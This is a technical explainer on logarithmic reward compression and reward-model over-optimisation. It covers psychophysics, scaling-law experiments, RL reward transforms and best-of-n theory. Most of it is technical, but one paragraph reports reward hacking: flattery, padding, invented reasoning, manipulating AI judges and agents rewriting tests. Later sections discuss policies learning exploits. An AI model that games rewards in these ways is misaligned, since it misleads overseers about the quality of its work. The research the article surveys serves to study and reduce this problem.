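# Logarithmic Compression of Rewards and Over-Optimisation of Reward Models

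## The Weber–Fechner law, reward models and over-optimisation

When developers train a language model, each response it produces receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high rewards more common. Logarithmic compression replaces each reward with its logarithm, or with a similarly shaped function of it, before the algorithm uses it. This keeps the rewards in the same order but shrinks the gaps between large ones. For example, base-10 logarithms turn rewards of 10, 100 and 1,000 into 1, 2 and 3.

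Logarithmic compression of rewards has a precedent in human sensation, which grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus (the Weber–Fechner law), so very strong lights and sounds feel only a little stronger than moderate ones. For open-ended tasks, the reward often comes from a reward model, a second network that estimates what people would prefer. Reward models are known to give some poor responses very high scores. If a very high score counted only slightly more than a good one, training might steer fewer models towards those responses.

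### Weber, Fechner and Stevens

In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber found that people tell two weights apart by their ratio. Someone who can just distinguish 105 grams from 100 needs about 210 grams to notice a change from 200. Weber's law is the generalisation that the smallest noticeable change ΔI in a stimulus of intensity I is a fixed fraction w of I, or ΔI = wI. In this example, w is 5%.

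Nothing in that formula measures sensation. Both quantities are physical, and the observer only reports whether two stimuli differ. Gustav Fechner, who had been Weber's student, added the missing variable in 1860. In the standard derivation, which Algom sets out in *The Weber–Fechner Law*, Fechner assumes that every just-noticeable step feels equally large, so that each one adds the same amount c to the sensation S. Dividing ΔS = c by ΔI = wI, and treating the steps as very small, gives

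dS = k · dI/I, with k = c/w.

The next move is to add up the steps from I₀, the weakest stimulus a person can detect. This is the absolute threshold, and sensation there is zero. The sum is Fechner's law:

S = k ln(I/I₀).

Multiplying the stimulus by a fixed factor therefore adds a fixed amount of sensation. In *Elements of Psychophysics*, Fechner illustrated the effect with base-10 logarithms. Adding 10 to 10 increases the logarithm by 0.301, while adding 10 to 1,000 increases it by 0.0043, about a seventieth as much. The stimulus enters the formula only as a multiple of the threshold I₀. Below I₀ the formula gives negative numbers, which Fechner took to represent unconscious sensations.

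This derivation depends mostly on the assumption of equal steps, which Weber's law does not support. Algom points out that someone could accept Weber's law and assume instead that the just-noticeable step in sensation grows in proportion to the sensation. The same calculus then yields a power law, S = M·Iᵇ. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens championed that form in the 1950s, after experiments in which people gave numbers to how strong a stimulus felt. It fits many senses better than the logarithm does, but with widely varying exponents. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, cite 0.33 for the brightness of a small target and 3.5 for an electric shock to the fingertips. At an exponent of 3.5, doubling the current multiplies the rated sensation by about eleven.

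Algom objects that Stevens never justified treating the numbers people gave as direct measures of sensation, and Zhou and colleagues note that both Weber's law and Stevens's power law fail at low intensities. The senses therefore offer a precedent for compression, but a weaker one for the logarithm in particular, and electric shock is a precedent for expansion instead. Economics arguably offers a closer precedent. Algom recounts that, more than a century before Fechner, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli derived a logarithm for the value of money by assuming that a small gain matters in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has.

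### Training on a learned score

A *reward model* is a network, trained on human preferences, that gives a response a single score. To build one, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which they prefer. They then fit the network with the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 that turns two scores into the chance of one response being preferred to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

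Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the score, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a probability. The predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response is 73% when it leads by one point and 95% when it leads by three. Fitting adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under this rule. The rule uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, and the scores have no natural zero.

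The language model in training is called the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The usual aim, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) writes out in full, is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score. The second is the KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy π_ref. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two policies' distributions are, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of responses on which the reward model trained. There is little reason to trust the scores far from those responses.

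Most training against a reward model uses one of two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected, in steps small enough to keep each new policy close to the previous one. A separate value network estimates the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no value network, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each a group-normalised advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

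Best-of-n draws n responses from a policy without training it and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. The selected responses still follow a different distribution from the original ones, and the standard formula for the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000, this is about 6 nats, the unit of divergence under natural logarithms.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Over-optimisation is training a policy against a reward model for so long that the true quality of its responses falls while their score keeps rising. Measuring it with human judges is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy"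 reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the proxy and gold scores during optimisation.

The gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two simple curves fit:

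- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gold score, measured from zero at the start, and a and b are constants that differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. The reinforcement learning curve turns down more gradually and peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning curve cannot be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it also fit the data they later collected up to n = 60,000.

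Larger proxies had a smaller b, so quality held up for longer. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but reached its peak at almost the same distance. In this setting, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not change the gold score, so its effect on quality resembled stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

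The explanation Gao and colleagues favour for the fall in gold score is that optimisation moves the policy away from the responses in the reward model's training data, to places where features that used to accompany quality no longer do. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy score can keep rising with length well after extra length has stopped helping. Noise in the proxy score may also explain the fall, but only some kinds of noise would. Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, expected quality rises whenever the proxy score does. Choosing responses by proxy score would still select partly for luck, so their quality would be lower than their scores suggest. A similar result holds for small bounded noise. The noise may break these assumptions, for instance by having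 a heavy tail, in which extreme values are too common for any exponential bound.

The gold model only stands in for human judgement, and the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, and the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these too. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape of the curve.

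Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much the preference data limits the gain. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation adds no more gain, and doubling the gain requires raising M to about the fourth power. Their experiments, with M from 600 to 300,000, agree with the slow growth but are weaker evidence for its exact form. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance and log M explained 99.0%.

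By 2026 researchers were treating over-optimisation as one part of a wider problem, usually called reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey cases including padded answers, flattery, invented reasoning, manipulation of an AI judge, and coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass. They trace all of these to a gap between what developers want and the reward, whether it is learned or comes from an automatic checker. They call the eventual drop in quality "a structural guarantee", but fitted curves from particular models can't establish that. They use "compression" to mean the loss of information when many human values are combined into a single number, rather than logarithmic compression.

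### The proposal, and two meanings of "extreme"

The proposal is to replace a reward r with log r and leave the rest of the training procedure unchanged, in the expectation that the resulting policy will pursue extreme scores less. The logarithm requires r to be positive, but some variants relax this, such as log(1 + r), which accepts a reward of zero. All of them are forms of *compression*, meaning increasing transforms that shrink differences between large values more than differences between small ones. A square root is also a form of compression and corresponds to a Stevens exponent of one half. A *bounded transform*, such as a sigmoid or a simple cap, goes further and puts a fixed ceiling on the output. The logarithm increases more and more slowly but has no ceiling.

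If three responses have rewards of 10, 20 and 1,000, the second leads the first by 10 points and the third leads the first by 990, which is 99 times as much. After a natural logarithm, these leads are 0.7 and 4.6. The third response still ranks highest, but its lead over the first is now less than seven times the second's.

How much logarithmic compression would help depends on what people mean when they complain that extreme values drive training. They may mean that a few samples with huge rewards dominate the updates. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each sampled response affects the policy in proportion to its reward, so a response worth 1,000 has a hundred times the influence of one worth 10. With logarithms, it has three times the influence. Large differences in influence can make learning unstable even when every reward is correct. For example, if programs are rewarded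 for their speedup, one that really does run a thousand times faster than the original can outweigh everything else in the batch.

The complaint may instead be that the policy settles on *exploits*, responses that score far higher than their true quality warrants. An exploit's score needn't be an outlier. If a reward model overrates padding by a steady half point on every prompt, no single sample looks alarming, but training will still fill the policy's answers with padding. Compression makes that half point worth more or less depending on where it falls on the scale, but doesn't turn it into a penalty.

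Over-optimisation can occur even when no sample dominates the updates. Best-of-n makes no updates at all, yet in Gao and colleagues' experiment the gold score under best-of-n rose to a peak and then fell.

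## Where a logarithm can enter training and what each placement changes

A reward model gives one score to a finished response, but in reinforcement learning an agent, such as a program that plays a game or controls a robot, often takes many steps and may receive a reward at each one. The return is the sum of those rewards over an episode, such as one game, and the usual aim is to maximise the average return. Many algorithms, including PPO, use a value network to predict the return still to come, and the agent learns from the difference between prediction and outcome.

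A designer can apply a logarithm to each step's reward, to the whole return, to the number the value network predicts, or to the size of the update. Taking logarithms of rewards or returns changes the goal of training. Taking the logarithm of the value network's target can leave the goal unchanged if the algorithm undoes it carefully. Compressing the updates can also change the goal.

### Each step's reward or the whole return

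Suppose one episode pays 10 and then 10 again, while another pays 1 and then 100. With base-10 logarithms, the totals are:

| | Pays 10 and 10 | Pays 1 and 100 | Better episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the rewards | 20 | 101 | 1 and 100 |
| Sum of the logarithms | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | tie |
| Logarithm of the sum | 1.30 | 2.00 | 1 and 100 |

The episodes tie in the middle row because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the rewards, and both products are 100. Taking the logarithm of each step's reward therefore favours episodes with evenly spread rewards. An agent trained this way would prefer rewards of 10 and 11 to rewards of 1 and 100.

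It also makes the choice of unit matter. A reward of 1 adds nothing to the total, and a smaller one counts as a penalty. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, each rewarded step gains an extra point, so longer episodes become more attractive although the task is the same. Using log(1 + r) avoids the negative numbers but breaks the tie. With natural logarithms, the episode paying 1 and 100 scores 5.3, while the other scores 4.8.

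A logarithm on the whole return keeps episodes in their original order. It can still change which policy is best when outcomes vary, as they usually do, because training maximises an average. Suppose one policy returns 10 every time, while another returns 1 or 100 with equal probability. The second has a much higher average return, 50.5 compared with 10, but the average base-10 logarithm is 1 for both, so training on the logarithm treats them as equally good. This is risk aversion, which Bernoulli's logarithm for the value of money also produces. Averaging logarithms ranks policies by the geometric mean of their returns, which is never higher than the ordinary mean.

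When a language model gets a single score for a whole response, the step's reward and the return are the same number, so these two placements coincide. The variation in scores then comes from the policy's own sampling, and risk aversion discourages unreliable policies rather than high scores. A policy that scores 100 through an exploit in half its responses and 1 in the rest has an average base-10 logarithm of 1, the same as a policy that always scores 10. But a policy that produces the exploit every time has an average of 2, so training still favours it.

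### Clipping and rescaling in Atari agents

Most of the compression methods used in games and robotics were developed to keep learning stable when rewards are correct but vary widely in size, not to guard against faulty rewards.

An early example is DQN (deep Q-network), an agent that learned to play Atari video games. For each possible action it estimates a Q-value, the return it can expect after taking that action, and it mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Because scores differ greatly in scale from game to game, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced every positive reward during training with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This limited the size of the errors and made it easier to use one learning rate for all seven games tested, but the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

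Later versions of DQN clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which keeps only the sign of the reward when scores are whole numbers. Clipping is a bounded transform, so it discards more than a logarithm does. An episode with rewards of 10 and 10, one with 1 and 100, and one with 1 and 1 all total 2 after clipping. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that clipping makes an agent maximise how often it gets a reward instead of how much it gets. In Ms. Pac-Man a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost can be worth 1,600, but an agent trained on clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, give the example of a bowling game with a single throw, in which knocking down one pin would be as good as knocking down all ten. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement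 Learning Research* (2025) also criticises clipping because an agent can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, even when they follow from very different situations.

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed PopArt as a replacement. It keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the value network's targets, and trains the network on (Y − μ)/σ instead of the raw target Y. These estimates shift as the agent improves, and each shift would normally disturb every prediction the network already makes. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the weights w and the offset b of the network's last layer at the same moment:

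w_new = (σ/σ_new) · w and b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new.

PopArt leaves predictions in the original units unchanged. It only shifts and stretches the scale, so it isn't a form of compression. A 1,600-point ghost still adds 64 times as much to the return as a 25-point pellet.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested PopArt on 57 Atari games. For each game, they measured the median size of the gradients, which determine how far each update moves the network's weights. With raw rewards, the medians for 95% of games spanned more than six orders of magnitude. Clipping reduced that to almost four, and PopArt to less than two. PopArt scored at least as well as clipping on 32 of the games, and its agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man.

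The PopArt agent did worse than the clipped agent on some games. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot a mothership quickly and advance to the next level, which earned many points at once. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored higher. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that this was partly because both agents planned only about a dozen seconds ahead. Ignoring large rewards can therefore help by accident, even when every reward is correct.

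*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper on learned rewards, also used linear rescaling. The scale of its reward predictor was arbitrary because the predictor was used only to compare totals. The researchers normalised the predictor's output to a standard deviation of 0.05 so that they could keep the training settings they used with real rewards. This did not make errors smaller relative to the differences between behaviours. If the predictor rated one behaviour ten points too high, on a scale where good and bad behaviour differed by five, the error was still twice that difference after rescaling.

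### Compressing what the value network predicts

Pohlen and colleagues wanted to avoid clipping without exposing the network to enormous targets. In ordinary Q-learning, the target for an action's value is

r + γ · (value of the best next action),

where r is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Pohlen and colleagues trained the network to predict a compressed value h(Q) instead. To form a target, their algorithm converts the network's prediction for the next step back into ordinary units, adds the uncompressed reward, and compresses the total:

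h(r + γ · h⁻¹(compressed value of the best next action)).

Their h is a signed square root with a small linear term:

h(z) = sign(z) · (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

The compression function used by Pohlen and colleagues turns 100 into about 10 and 10,000 into about 199. Rewards enter at full size, and the algorithm compresses only their discounted total. Pohlen and colleagues prove that when the outcome of every action is certain, the best policy is the same as without compression.

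When outcomes are uncertain, the network averages values that are already compressed, which distorts the result. For the gamble between 1 and 100, the true average is 50.5, but averaging the two values of h and converting back gives about 34, and a logarithm would give 10. The compression therefore brings back some risk aversion, although it was meant only to make the numbers easier to learn. Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not preserve the ordinary values when outcomes are random. Their convergence proof for that case covers discount factors below about 0.02, and they used 0.999.

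The full agent beat an average human on 40 of 42 Atari games, helped also by human demonstrations, a larger network and an extra loss term for stability. In a test on six games, removing the transform left learning stable but lowered scores significantly. Replacing it with PopArt also gave worse results, possibly because the training data contained very large rewards from the start, before PopArt's running estimates had adapted. *Agent57* (2020) describes a later Atari agent that uses the same kind of transformed target.

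A logarithm can also solve a problem that has little to do with large rewards. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) asked why agents learn poorly when the discount factor is low. Suppose a corridor has a reward of 1 at one end. If stepping towards the reward is worth γⁿ, stepping away is worth γⁿ⁺², because the agent then needs two more steps to reach it. With γ = 0.5, the difference between the two actions is about 0.19 when n is 2, but less than a millionth when n is 20. A network that shares its weights across the whole corridor has difficulty getting both differences right. Taking the logarithm of the values makes the difference 2 ln(1/γ), or about 1.39, everywhere in the corridor.

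Van Seijen and colleagues checked that this unevenness, rather than the small size of the differences, was the cause. Multiplying all rewards by 100 made the differences 100 times larger, and adding 100 to every value made them smaller relative to the total. Neither change affected performance much.

Their method, logarithmic Q-learning, stores values as

f(x) = c · ln(x + γᵏ) + d.

The constants c and d only stretch and shift the result. The term γᵏ keeps the logarithm finite when x is zero and sets roughly the smallest value the network can represent accurately. It is a little like Fechner's threshold I₀, but the designer chooses it.

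Averaging logarithms would again undervalue gambles, so van Seijen and colleagues split each update into two steps. The algorithm first moves the current value Q a small fraction a of the way towards the new target U, in ordinary units:

Û = Q + a(U − Q).

It then moves the stored logarithm towards f(Û). When a is small, Û stays close to Q, and the logarithm is nearly a straight line over that distance, so averaging logarithms adds little error. Ignoring the small term γᵏ, the learned value of the gamble between 1 and 100 settles at 10 when a = 1, and at about 48 when a = 0.1, the setting van Seijen and colleagues used in their experiments. As a shrinks to zero, the value approaches the correct 50.5. To handle negative rewards, the method learns separate values for gains and losses, converts both back to ordinary units and subtracts. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the learned values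 converge to the ordinary Q-values, provided that a goes to zero and the usual conditions on step sizes hold.

One test of the method used a corridor of 50 positions, with +1 at one end, −1 at the other, and a 25% chance that each move goes the wrong way. Ordinary Q-learning failed to find the best policy below a certain discount factor. The logarithmic version found it at every discount factor tested, according to Microsoft Research's *Logarithmic mapping allows for low discount factors*, a plain-language account of the work. On 55 Atari games, a version of DQN with the logarithm performed strongly at a discount factor of 0.96, whereas ordinary DQN had done best at 0.99. Even with the logarithm, much lower factors gave worse results.

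DreamerV3 also compresses predictions but avoids the averaging problem in a different way. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, built this agent to learn a model of its environment and practise inside it, using the same settings for more than 150 tasks. Their compressing function is

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1).

Symlog accepts negative numbers, hardly changes values near zero and turns 1,000 into 6.9. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes symlog's purpose as stable training with the same settings across tasks.

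For rewards and returns, which can be random, DreamerV3's networks assign probabilities to a fixed list of values instead of predicting a single compressed number. The values are spaced exponentially between about −485 million and +485 million, and the prediction is their probability-weighted average, in ordinary units. For the gamble between 1 and 100, the network can put half its probability near each outcome and predict 50.5. The size of each update depends on the probabilities, not the values attached to them, so a huge return doesn't cause a huge update.

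The part of DreamerV3 that chooses actions still maximises the ordinary discounted sum of rewards. Hafner and colleagues divide large returns by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, which keeps a few outliers from setting the scale, but this is again linear rescaling. When they removed components one at a time on 14 tasks, this rescaling and the exponentially spaced predictions were among the most important for performance, behind one part of the environment model's training.

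DreamerV3 and logarithmic Q-learning both restore the original rewards before choosing an action. Designers want this when the rewards are right, but it also restores any errors in them. If a bug in a game gave 1,000 points for driving in circles, DreamerV3 would learn to predict that reward smoothly, and the logarithm would not make driving in circles any less attractive.

### Compressing the size of the update

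The remaining option is to leave rewards and targets alone and compress the error that drives each update. In temporal-difference learning, the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the predicted return from the current state and V(s′) is the prediction one step later. Normally the update is proportional to δ. DQN clipped these errors to between −1 and 1, in addition to clipping the rewards.

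Clipping errors changes what the network learns. Suppose the return is 1 nine times out of ten and 100 otherwise, for an average of 10.9. With ordinary updates, the estimate settles at that average. If errors are clipped at one point, it settles at about 1.1, because an error of 99 points moves the estimate no further than an error of one point. This would be useful if the occasional 100 were a mistake. But if the return were 100 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise, the estimate would settle at about 99.9, above the true average of 90.1. Clipping errors reduces the influence of rare scores, whether high or low, so it would offer no protection once a policy had learned to produce an exploit regularly.

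Takahashi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Weber–Fechner law in temporal difference learning derived from control as inference*, connect this kind of update to the law of sensation directly. They start from a framework called control as inference, which treats good behaviour as a question of probability. In their version, the probability that an agent in state s is behaving optimally is

p_V = exp(κ(V(s) − R_max)),

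where R_max is the highest possible reward and κ sets how sharply the probability falls below that maximum. A second probability, p_Q, uses the value Q of a particular action in place of V. Making the two agree gives an update of size

(1 − λ)(Q − V) + λ ln[(1 − p_V)/(1 − p_Q)], with λ = 1/(1 + κ).

The difference Q − V is approximately the usual error δ. As κ grows, λ shrinks to zero and ordinary temporal-difference learning is all that remains. Earlier work had taken that limit because R_max is usually unknown, which makes the logarithmic term impossible to compute. Takahashi and colleagues kept the term and showed that, for values close to the maximum, it is approximately

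ln[(R_max − V)/(R_max − Q)].

This has the same form as Fechner's law, but the "stimulus" is the distance to the highest possible reward, so the term is most sensitive near the maximum. If R_max is 100, an improvement from 50 to 51 gives a term of 0.02, while an improvement from 98 to 99 gives 0.69, about 34 times as much. The raw form therefore strengthens the influence of extreme scores, which makes it unsuitable for anyone hoping to weaken that influence.

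To make the term computable, Takahashi and colleagues split rewards into positive rewards and punishments, each with its own value function and policy. Punishments can't rise above zero, so zero serves as their maximum, and updates become more sensitive as the expected punishment shrinks. Positive rewards have no known maximum but can't fall below zero, so the researchers reversed the definition to measure from zero upwards, which gives a term close to ln(Q/V). An improvement from 1 to 2 then counts 35 times as much as one from 50 to 51, so this half of the method does compress large rewards. It also has the usual side effect of undervaluing gambles, and on its own the term would value the one between 1 and 100 at 10.

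The rewards in the experiments were formulas based on quantities such as joint angles and speeds, so the experiments did not test the method against faulty scores. The first task was to swing up a simulated pendulum and hold it still, with 50 training runs per setting. A strong logarithmic term for both rewards and punishments slowed the growth of rewards but limited a temporary rise in punishments early in training. A strong term for punishments and a weak one for rewards kept most of that benefit, and rewards eventually reached the same level as with the ordinary method.

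In the second task, a three-fingered robot hand had to turn a valve. In simulation, with 20 runs per setting, learning slowed when the researchers applied the logarithmic term only to rewards, which compressed the large ones. Applying it only to punishments gave the best results on both measures.

On the real robot, Takahashi and colleagues tested only the combination of both halves, because separate tests would have cost too much. They trained five policies with each method and tested each policy ten times. The logarithmic version brought the valve to within 45 degrees of the target in 41 of 50 tests, compared with 35 of 50 for the ordinary method, although it received slightly worse punishments. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because each method had only five trained policies. Takahashi and colleagues think the gain came from learning faster from the few early attempts that happened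 to turn the valve the right way. That would be an effect on small rewards, not extreme ones.

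## Rankings, percentiles and pass–fail rewards: where compression has no effect

Because compression keeps rewards in the same order, it makes no difference to methods that use only the order. The proof takes two lines. If f is strictly increasing, so that a larger input always gives a larger output, then

r(y₁) > r(y₂) exactly when f(r(y₁)) > f(r(y₂)),

and the response with the highest r in any set also has the highest f(r).

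Best-of-n therefore keeps the same response with or without the logarithm. Rejection sampling, which draws responses until one reaches a threshold, also accepts the same responses if the designer transforms the threshold too. For example, a raw score of at least 100 becomes a base-10 logarithm of at least 2. The logarithm also doesn't change the best policy when training maximises average reward with no KL penalty and nothing limits the probabilities the policy can learn. That policy always gives the top-scoring response to each prompt, and the top-scoring response is the same under either reward. Real networks can't fit every prompt perfectly, so compression could still affect which prompts they handle well.

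Compression does not change how these methods over-optimise. If Gao and colleagues had shifted their proxy scores to be positive and then taken logarithms, best-of-n would have selected the same responses, and the gold score would have risen and fallen along the same curve.

A cap is different because it isn't strictly increasing. If a designer caps scores at 100, responses scoring 500 and 1,000 become tied, and best-of-n needs a tie-breaking rule.

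### What happens to best-of-n as n grows

Suppose one response in 1,000 is an exploit, and exploits outscore everything else. Best-of-10 returns an exploit about 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10% and best-of-1,000 about 63%. These rates are the same whether the exploits lead by one point or by a million.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed this problem in general. They measured the reward model's error ε as the root-mean-square difference between its scores and true quality, on responses from the starting policy. They then compared best-of-n with a better target policy. Once n is large enough, and ignoring constant factors, the shortfall in true quality is at most

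R_max · A · log(R_max/ε)/n + ε√n.

R_max is the highest possible reward, and A is large when the starting policy rarely produces the target's responses. As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, but the second term grows because the sample also contains more responses that the reward model badly overrates.

Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the shortfall does grow roughly as ε√n. Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can have a shortfall of about ε^(2/3), while the best possible method has one of about ε. For an error of 0.001, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n first rose and then fell as n increased.

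The alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, accepts each sampled response with a probability that depends on how far its score exceeds a cut-off. The acceptance weight grows only in proportion to that excess, which limits how much more likely any response can become. InferenceTimePessimism's guarantee does not get worse as the number of samples, n, increases. The method uses the size of the scores, so taking their logarithm would change its output.

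Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, questioned the earlier analysis's use of squared error. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-n selects. It's also unclear whether true quality has a numerical scale when people only compare responses. Sriraman and Block instead measured how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two typical responses is better. They measured success by the win rate, the chance that a selected response beats one from the starting policy. Taking the logarithm of the rewards changes neither the disagreement rate nor the win rate.

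By these measures, best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor if the user chooses n well, but it still over-optimises if n is too large. Best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as under the starting policy, so it can also magnify rare disagreements up to n times.

As a simple fix, Sriraman and Block propose drawing at random from the top 1/M of the samples instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In the example with one exploit per 1,000 responses, setting M to 100 means drawing from the top 1%, so the method would return an exploit about 10% of the time. This holds even with a million samples, when best-of-n would return an exploit almost every time. However, the user has to choose M, usually without knowing how common exploits are. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where people don't need performance to hold up as n grows.

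The repair is equivalent to capping every score at the cut-off for the top 1/M and breaking ties at random. A cap can therefore protect best-of-n where a logarithm can't, because it removes the ranking among scores above the cut-off.

### Percentiles and their logarithm

Converting scores to percentiles discards their size. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a response's calibrated reward C as the chance that it outscores a random response to the same prompt from the starting policy, with a tie counting as half. Suppose the starting policy produces three responses equally often, with scores of 10, 20 and 1,000. Their calibrated rewards are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. Raising the top score to a million would not change these values, nor would taking logarithms of the scores before calibrating them.

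Taking the logarithm after the conversion does have an effect, because C is now the quantity being compressed. Under a KL penalty, the best policy for a reward R multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If R = log C, the multiplier is

exp((log C)/β) = C^(1/β).

Best-of-n produces the same kind of multiplier. The selected response falls below percentile u only if all n samples do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives a density of n·uⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n multiplies each response's starting probability by n·Cⁿ⁻¹. The two policies are identical when 1/β = n − 1, or

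n = 1 + 1/β.

A KL coefficient of 0.1 therefore corresponds to best-of-11, and 0.01 to best-of-101. The match is exact if no two responses tie, and close if each response is improbable, as long texts usually are. A policy trained this way has the same weakness as best-of-n. If one in 1,000 responses is a top-scoring exploit and the coefficient is 0.001, the trained policy would give exploits about 63% of the time.

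Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, arrived at the same connection from the opposite direction. They wanted a policy that imitates best-of-n, so that users could get similar quality from a single sample. A simplified version of their training objective is

(n − 1) · E[log F] − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where F is the chance that a random response from the starting policy scores lower. Dividing by n − 1 gives a KL coefficient of 1/(n − 1), which agrees with the formula above. Scores affect the objective only through F, so any strictly increasing transform leaves it unchanged. Amini and colleagues suggest that this may make training less sensitive to outliers and to the scale of the rewards.

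Using the log of a response's percentile as its reward would help when a few huge rewards dominate the updates. The top response gets 0 and one at the 90th percentile gets −0.105, however far apart their scores were. But the log doesn't change the order of the responses, so an exploit that ranks first still gets the highest reward.

Amini and colleagues tested their method by training a small language model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They plotted reward and win rate against distance from the starting model. On each plot, their method produced half of the models that no other trained model beat on both measures. The test shows that the method gains reward efficiently, but not whether it resists errors in the classifier.

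### InfAlign's comparison of transforms

Balashankar and colleagues designed *InfAlign* for cases where someone samples several responses from a policy and selects one, such as a user keeping the best or an attacker keeping the most harmful. They prove that the best policy for any such procedure is also optimal for an ordinary KL-penalised problem with a suitably transformed reward. Their practical method converts scores to percentiles, transforms the percentiles, then trains as usual.

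To choose a transform, they calculated the win rate that an idealised policy could reach at a given KL divergence. "Identity" in the table means using C unchanged.

| Response used | Identity | Logarithm | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sample | Optimal | Nearly optimal | Worse than both |
| Best of 2 or 4 | Better than the logarithm | Worse than identity | Nearly optimal, with e^(5C) or e^(10C) |
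| Worst of 2 or 4 | Worse than the logarithm | Better than identity | Nearly optimal, with −e^(−5C) or −e^(−10C) |

The identity and the logarithm perform similarly for single samples because strong optimisation concentrates the policy where C is near 1, and there log C is close to C − 1. With β = 0.1, the logarithm makes top-ranked responses 11 times as common as before, and the identity makes them 10 times as common. The two differ more lower down the ranking, where a median response becomes about 1% as common as before with the logarithm and about 7% with the identity.

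The positive exponential works well when a user will keep the best of several samples, because it widens the gaps near the top. The negative exponential, a form of compression, works well when an attacker will keep the worst sample, because it puts more weight on avoiding low-ranked responses. This use of compression depends on the reward model ranking harmful responses low. If the reward model ranks an exploit at the top, all of these transforms make the exploit more common.

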